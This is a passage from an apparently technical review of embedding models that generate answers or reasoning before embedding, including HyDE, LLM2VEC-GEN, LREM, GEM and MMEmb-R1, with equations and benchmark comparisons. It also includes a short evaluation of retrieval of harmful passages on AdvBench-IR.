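2. Contriever, an encoder trained without labels, embeds each passage and the question.
3. The software averages these embeddings and searches for documents close to the average.

For $N$ passages $\hat d_k$, a question $q$ and an encoder $f$, the query embedding is

$$\hat v_q=\frac{1}{N+1}\left[f(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(\hat d_k)\right]$$

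The passages may contain false details. Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out many of these when it compresses a passage into one vector, and the search returns only real documents in any case. The table shows nDCG@10 on two sets of web search questions.

| System | DL19 | DL20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Contriever | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Contriever with HyDE (InstructGPT, 175B) | 61.3 | 57.9 |
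| Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuned Contriever with HyDE (InstructGPT, 175B) | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned Contriever with HyDE (Flan-T5, 11B) | 60.2 | 62.1 |

HyDE adds about 16 points to the score of the encoder trained without labelled data. With the fine-tuned encoder, using InstructGPT to generate answers adds 5.3 points on one set and almost nothing on the other, and using the smaller Flan-T5 lowers both scores. A generated answer therefore helps most when the encoder is weak and the generator is strong. HyDE uses separate models for generation and embedding, so its success isn't evidence that one network can do both.

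### InBedder and GIRCSE

HyDE has to generate whole passages before each search. *Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces InBedder, a method that embeds an expected answer without writing it out. InBedder treats an instruction as a question about the text. For example, "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should have similar embeddings if the question is "Do they love animals?" and different ones if it is "What animals do they love?"

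"Answer is All You Need" fine-tuned language models on about 200,000 questions about short passages, with words such as "the" removed from the answers. The shortened answers averaged fewer than three words. The first word of such an answer is usually informative, so the hidden state that predicts it can serve as the embedding. This is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so the model can process the prompt in one pass without generating the answer. PromptEOL also uses the last token's hidden state, but its prompt always asks for a one-word summary.

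InBedder follows instructions well but does poorly on most other embedding tasks. *Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* ranked it first on instruction-following and 20th on MTEB. Adding generated text to the input of E5-Mistral similarly raised it from 10th to 5th on instruction-following but lowered it from 4th to 12th on MTEB. The paper argues that this happens because language models learn to write fluent text, which isn't necessarily useful for comparing meanings.

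The paper's own method, GIRCSE, uses contrastive training to determine what the model generates. At each step the model computes a probability $p_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, as usual. But instead of picking one token, it averages the input vectors $e_i$ of all of them:

$$d=\sum_i p_i\,e_i$$

Each input the model generates for itself is a "soft token", an average of token vectors weighted by their probabilities. If "sad" has a probability of 0.7 and "angry" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the vector for "sad" plus 0.3 times the vector for "angry". Picking a single token would block the gradient, but soft tokens let the contrastive loss train every step of the generation. The model generates 5 to 20 soft tokens and averages their hidden states. The loss applies after each step, with a penalty whenever a step does worse than the one before it.

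GIRCSE's two versions ranked fifth and sixth on MTEB and second and third on instruction-following, after training on only 200,000 examples. They beat ordinary embedding models trained on the same data. Generating more soft tokens at test time steadily improved the embeddings. With caching, this adds at most about 10% more computation, but the slowdown may be larger because the model has to produce the tokens one after another.

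### LLM2VEC-GEN: predicting the embedding of an answer

In March 2026, BehnamGhader and colleagues introduced LLM2VEC-GEN, which learns to embed a model's likely answer without labelled pairs and without changing the model's weights. Training works as follows:

1. The language model answers 160,000 questions from an instruction dataset.
2. A teacher embeds each answer. The teacher is the same language model after LLM2Vec's short unsupervised adaptation.
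3. The software adds ten special tokens to the end of each question and runs the original model over the whole input.
4. Two small networks convert the ten tokens' final hidden states into one embedding, and an alignment loss pulls it towards the teacher's embedding of the answer.
5. The model also receives ten vectors from the first small network in place of the question, and a reconstruction loss trains these vectors to make it reproduce the answer.

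If $e$ is the teacher's embedding of the answer, $\hat e$ the new embedding, $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ the ten vectors and $r_j$ the tokens of the answer, the total loss for a question is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2-\sum_j\log P(r_j\mid p_1,\dots,p_{10},r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

Training changes only the special tokens' input vectors and the two small networks, which total 13 million parameters for Qwen3 4B. Training takes about three and a half hours on two H100 GPUs for Qwen3 8B. The system embeds a new text in one pass, without writing an answer. When generating text, it leaves out the special tokens, so the model writes as well as before.

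The table compares methods on version 2 of the English MTEB. All use Qwen3 8B, and BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the older methods themselves. They trained GIRCSE on the model's own answers instead of the labelled pairs it originally used.

| Method | Retrieval | Clustering | Classification | Similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE | 15.9 | 32.4 | 81.6 | 67.4 | 48.3 |
| InBedder | 11.0 | 48.6 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 50.5 |
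| GIRCSE, no labelled pairs | 36.3 | 50.9 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 56.5 |
| LLM2Vec (the teacher) | 42.7 | 40.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM2VEC-GEN | 43.3 | 49.8 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 61.9 |

HyDE and InBedder do best on classification, probably because the instruction asks for a label and the model's answer is a guess at that label. HyDE's retrieval score is surprisingly low given its large gains with Contriever, and may reflect the encoder used in this comparison more than the method.

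LLM2VEC-GEN improves on its teacher mainly in clustering and similarity, and hardly at all in retrieval. With Qwen3 4B, retrieval falls by 1.3 points. The gain over the teacher also varies between model families, at 5.1 points for Qwen3 8B but only 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

LLM2Vec with labelled training data scores 65.7, so LLM2VEC-GEN is 3.8 points behind. BehnamGhader and colleagues report closing over 60% of the gap to supervised methods, but these scores give 57%. When they used a supervised teacher, the student improved but beat the teacher only when they also trained the language model with LoRA. Predicting an answer may therefore add less once a model has learned from labelled pairs.

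The source of the answers used in training also matters little. On a ten-task subset of MTEB, Qwen3 4B scored 67.9 when trained on its own answers, 67.3 with the dataset's original answers and 67.1 with answers from Gemini 3 Flash. The reconstruction loss hardly affects the score, which is 67.5 without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict the embedding of a reasonable answer, regardless of its source.

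### Reasoning-heavy searches and harmful requests

If an embedding reflects a model's answer, it might also reflect abilities that appear only in answers, such as reasoning and refusing harmful requests. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks.

BRIGHT tests searches in which recognising a relevant document takes reasoning. Its 12 datasets cover science, economics, programming and mathematics, and many of the queries are real questions from online forums. *GEM* illustrates the difficulty with a user who knows the wind speed at 80 and 120 metres and asks whether averaging the two gives the speed at 100. One document correctly explains that wind speed doesn't rise linearly with height, and another wrongly recommends the average. Both are on the right topic, and the embedding model Promptriever gives the wrong one a slightly higher similarity to the question, 0.73 against 0.71.

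AdvBench-IR has 520 harmful requests and 1,796 passages, some harmful and some harmless. It measures how accurately the top five results find the harmful passages, so a lower score is safer.

| Test, Qwen3 8B | LLM2Vec | LLM2VEC-GEN | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English MTEB, version 2 | 56.8 | 61.9 | +5.1 | +9% |
| BRIGHT | 14.9 | 20.2 | +5.3 | +36% |
| AdvBench-IR | 54.2 | 45.0 | −9.2 | −17% |

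The gains on MTEB and BRIGHT are almost the same in points, but the gain on BRIGHT is four times as large in relative terms because the teacher's score was so low. The BRIGHT score of 20.2 is still modest, since GritLM 7B, which embeds queries directly, gets 20.9. But the gain on BRIGHT grows with model size, from 0.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 5.3 at 8 billion, as one would expect if the embeddings draw on the model's reasoning ability.

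LLM2VEC-GEN makes harmful searches less successful but far from impossible. The AdvBench-IR score is hard to interpret alone, because a model that is bad at all searches would seem very safe. But ordinary retrieval improved slightly, so worse retrieval overall doesn't explain the result. Training on answers from the smallest Qwen3 model made Qwen3 4B's embeddings less safe than the teacher's, which fits the idea that the protection comes from learning to predict refusals.

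### Turning the embeddings back into text

The reconstruction loss makes it possible to check what the model has encoded. Qwen3 8B generates a refusal when given the ten vectors for a request to explain how to commit fraud. When given the vectors for a question about where polar bears live, it generates the answer that they are native to the Arctic. In tests with another language model as judge, over 81% of the decoded texts were valid responses to the query, compared with almost none without the reconstruction loss.

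Decoded text can include details that are not in the vectors, because the language model may add them from its own knowledge. It might mention the Arctic, for example, even if a vector encoded only "polar bears". A more direct test passes the special tokens' hidden states through the language modelling head. For the polar bear question, the top tokens include "Arctic", "ice" and "snow", none of which is in the question. These states therefore contain part of the answer as well as the topic. But both tests use ten separate vectors, and a search index stores only the single embedding made from them, which may contain less information.

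### Reasoning in a shopping search

Other models generate reasoning before they embed a query. *Large Reasoning Embedding Models* (Tang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes one called LREM, built for the Chinese shopping site Taobao. For the query "Drinks That Are More Invigorating Than Tea", an ordinary embedding model mostly returned tea. LREM first generates up to 16 tokens of keywords that suggest suitable products, then embeds the query and the keywords together. It embeds products without this step, so the site can store their vectors in advance.

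LREM started from Qwen2.5 3B and trained in two stages. It first learned to imitate keywords from a larger model while training on a contrastive loss. Reinforcement learning then had it try eight sets of keywords per query and rewarded those that gave the right product a high rank. The main part of the reward is

$$r=1-\frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log N}$$

where $N$ is the number of products in the batch. With 256 products, the reward is 1 for first place, 0.5 for 16th and 0 for last.

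The table shows the percentage of known relevant products that each system found in its top 6,000, out of 76.6 million.

| System | Relevant products found, % |
|---|---|
| Direct embedding, causal attention | 32.5 |
| Direct embedding, bidirectional attention | 32.9 |
| LREM, imitation only | 32.5 |
| LREM, after reinforcement learning | 34.8 |
| The same, with empty reasoning | 31.6 |
| The same, with random tokens as reasoning | 30.2 |
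| The same, with the query repeated as reasoning | 32.5 |

Imitating a larger model's keywords gave no advantage over direct embedding. LREM beat the best direct model only after reinforcement learning, by 1.9 points. The tests with altered reasoning show that the gain depends on the content of the keywords, not just on the extra tokens. LREM also scored 3.2 points higher than its own empty-reasoning version, but that gap overstates the benefit of the keywords because LREM never learned to embed queries without them.

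Tang and colleagues designed the test for difficult queries, such as requests for cheaper alternatives. They also kept a training query only if keywords changed its search results. LREM's lead therefore applies to hard searches and could be smaller on ordinary ones. Average search time rose from 15 to 50 milliseconds, which was acceptable for Taobao, and the site began using the model in August 2025.

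### GEM: a paragraph of reasoning before each search

GEM, released in August 2026, is a version of Qwen3 4B that reasons before embedding a query. (It is unrelated to the earlier GEM, which compresses a text into one token.) The model writes out what the user is looking for and what would make a document relevant, then adds an embed token whose hidden state is the query embedding. It embeds documents without writing any reasoning. Training combines a contrastive loss with a next-token loss at a tenth of the weight, and uses synthetic documents that either meet the criteria in the reasoning or subtly fail them.

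The controls in *GEM* make it possible to separate several effects on BRIGHT:

| Model, all from Qwen3 4B | Reasoning at test time | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-only, ordinary training data | No | 21.4 |
| Embedding-only, GEM's training data | No | 24.5 |
| GEM, generation switched off | No | 21.0 |
| GEM | Yes | 29.1 |
| GEM's reasoning, embedded by a separate embedding-only model | Yes | 30.0 |

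GEM scores 7.7 points higher than the model in the first row, which is the headline gain of about 35%. Better training data accounts for 3.1 of those points. The remaining 4.6 are the best estimate of what reasoning adds, and they are good evidence that generating text can improve an embedding.

These results are weaker evidence for using one model. A separate encoder reading the same reasoning scores 0.9 points higher than GEM, so training both tasks together slightly lowers accuracy. But GEM can still write well, while the separate encoder, trained without a next-token loss, produces repetitive text. GEM scores 82.1 on GSM8K, compared with 76.9 for the original Qwen3 4B, and 89.6 on HumanEval, compared with 91.5. There is no generation-only control, so the cause of these differences is unclear.

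Reasoning also helps BM25, a search method that uses no embeddings. When GPT-4 wrote the reasoning, BM25's score on BRIGHT rose from 14.8 to 26.5 because the longer query contained more useful words. GritLM gained only 2.5 points from the same text. Much of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from the knowledge and vocabulary it adds, which another model could supply just as well.

Word matching is less useful when a user specifies what they don't want. FollowIR tests this by changing a search's instructions and measuring whether the ranking changes accordingly, on a scale from −100 to 100. GEM scores 11.7, compared with 7.3 for the embedding-only model trained on the same data. Adding GEM's reasoning to the queries of four other embedding models lowered this score for three of them. An encoder probably needs training on reasoning text before it can follow the conditions in such text.

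The main drawback is time. GEM takes 2.85 seconds per query when prompted for about 64 words of reasoning, whereas direct embedding takes milliseconds. It scores 27.3 at that length and 30.1 when prompted for 1,024 words, but longer reasoning brings no further gain. These times come from unoptimised software, but almost all of the delay comes from writing the reasoning. Computing the embedding afterwards takes about 25 milliseconds.

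### When reasoning makes embeddings worse

Easy queries may not need reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMEmb-R1*, give the example of matching a picture to the word "cat", where a long explanation only adds irrelevant detail. Their model, also called MMEmb-R1, embeds images, video and text, and learns when to reason. For each training query, they measured its similarity to the correct match with and without reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning when it increased this similarity, with a penalty for length.

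The table gives results on MMEB-V2, a benchmark of 78 tasks, for the version built on Qwen2-VL 2B.

| When the model reasons | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 60.4 |
| Always | 63.6 |
| When it chooses to | 65.0 |
| Whenever reasoning gives the better embedding | 66.2 |

The last row is an upper limit, because choosing perfectly requires knowing the right answer. Reasoning about every query scores 3.2 points higher than never reasoning, but selective reasoning adds another 1.4 points and is 1.7 times as fast. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, accuracy peaked when the model reasoned about 74% of the queries and fell by 0.8 points when it reasoned about nearly all of them.

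### Better reasoners that don't embed better

In January 2026, *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* reported that a language model that is better at reasoning is not a better starting point for an embedding model. Backbones with and without extra reinforcement learning for reasoning scored almost the same after identical contrastive training. All of these models embed a text in one pass, without writing any reasoning.

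| Backbone | Multilingual MTEB: before / after reinforcement learning | Code tasks: before / after | BRIGHT: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.3 / 51.3 | 57.4 / 57.5 | 14.1 / 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.7 / 54.5 | 59.0 / 58.7 | 17.7 / 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 46.2 / 46.3 | 45.5 / 45.9 | 9.0 / 9.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 59.9 / 59.8 | 63.9 / 64.6 | 18.1 / 18.2 |

All the differences are smaller than 0.7 points. A few are larger than the variation between random seeds, so the effect may not be zero, but it is too small to make reinforcement learning worthwhile for this purpose.

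To find out why, the researchers compared the hidden states of each pair at three levels:

- **Coordinates.** They checked whether each number in one model's vectors rises and falls with the same number in the other's.
- **Geometry.** They compared the arrangement of the vectors, ignoring rotations. For the overall arrangement they used a measure called linear CKA. For local structure, they checked whether each token had the same nearest neighbours in both models.
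- **Function.** They trained a linear classifier on one model's states and tested it on the other's.

Linear CKA starts from two tables, $K_X$ and $K_Y$, which list the dot products between all pairs of vectors in each model after centring. It then computes the cosine similarity of the tables:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\text{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

If one model's vectors are a rotated copy of the other's, all the dot products match and the result is 1.

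Reinforcement learning left the overall arrangement largely intact, and classifiers still transferred well. Long training shifted the coordinates, but contrastive training brought the two models back into alignment, mostly within its first 200 steps. The researchers call this "manifold realignment", and it fits their argument that reinforcement learning preserves what the model learned in pretraining.

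The local structure did change, however. In the main pair, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in the two models was 0.48, or roughly six or seven shared neighbours, and contrastive training didn't restore the rest. Search depends on which vectors are closest, so one might expect this change to affect the scores. But the analysis compared individual tokens, and the differences may average out when a model pools the tokens into one embedding. The similarity measures therefore make the null result plausible but don't fully explain it.

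### Does the model have to reason when it embeds?

The null result is compatible with the gains from GEM. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching an answer through many written steps, each of which becomes input for the next. A model that embeds a query in one pass writes no steps, so it can make little use of what it learned.

When a model does write its reasoning, the quality of that reasoning seems to matter. In one GEM experiment, Llama 3.2 3B scored 22.7 on BRIGHT after training on data built from its own reasoning and 27.5 after training on data built from Qwen3 4B's. A more direct test would train the pairs of backbones from the null result as GEM does, then compare the models in each pair with reasoning switched on and off. If this explanation is right, the better reasoner should score higher only with reasoning switched on.

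LLM2VEC-GEN shows that a model doesn't need to write out its answer or reasoning before embedding. It improves scores on BRIGHT in a single pass, because its training makes the embedding depend on what the model would answer. ULME's predictive loss applies a similar idea to labelled training. Merely including written reasoning in the training data is less reliable. With reasoning switched off, MMEmb-R1 scores 1.2 points higher than a version trained only on direct embedding, but GEM scores 3.5 points lower than an embedding-only model trained on the same data.

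It isn't yet clear how much of the benefit of written reasoning a model can get in a single pass. GEM scores 9 points higher on BRIGHT than LLM2VEC-GEN with Qwen3 8B, but GEM was also trained on labelled search data. Training both methods on the same backbone and data would show whether the gain from writing out the reasoning justifies the extra seconds it takes.
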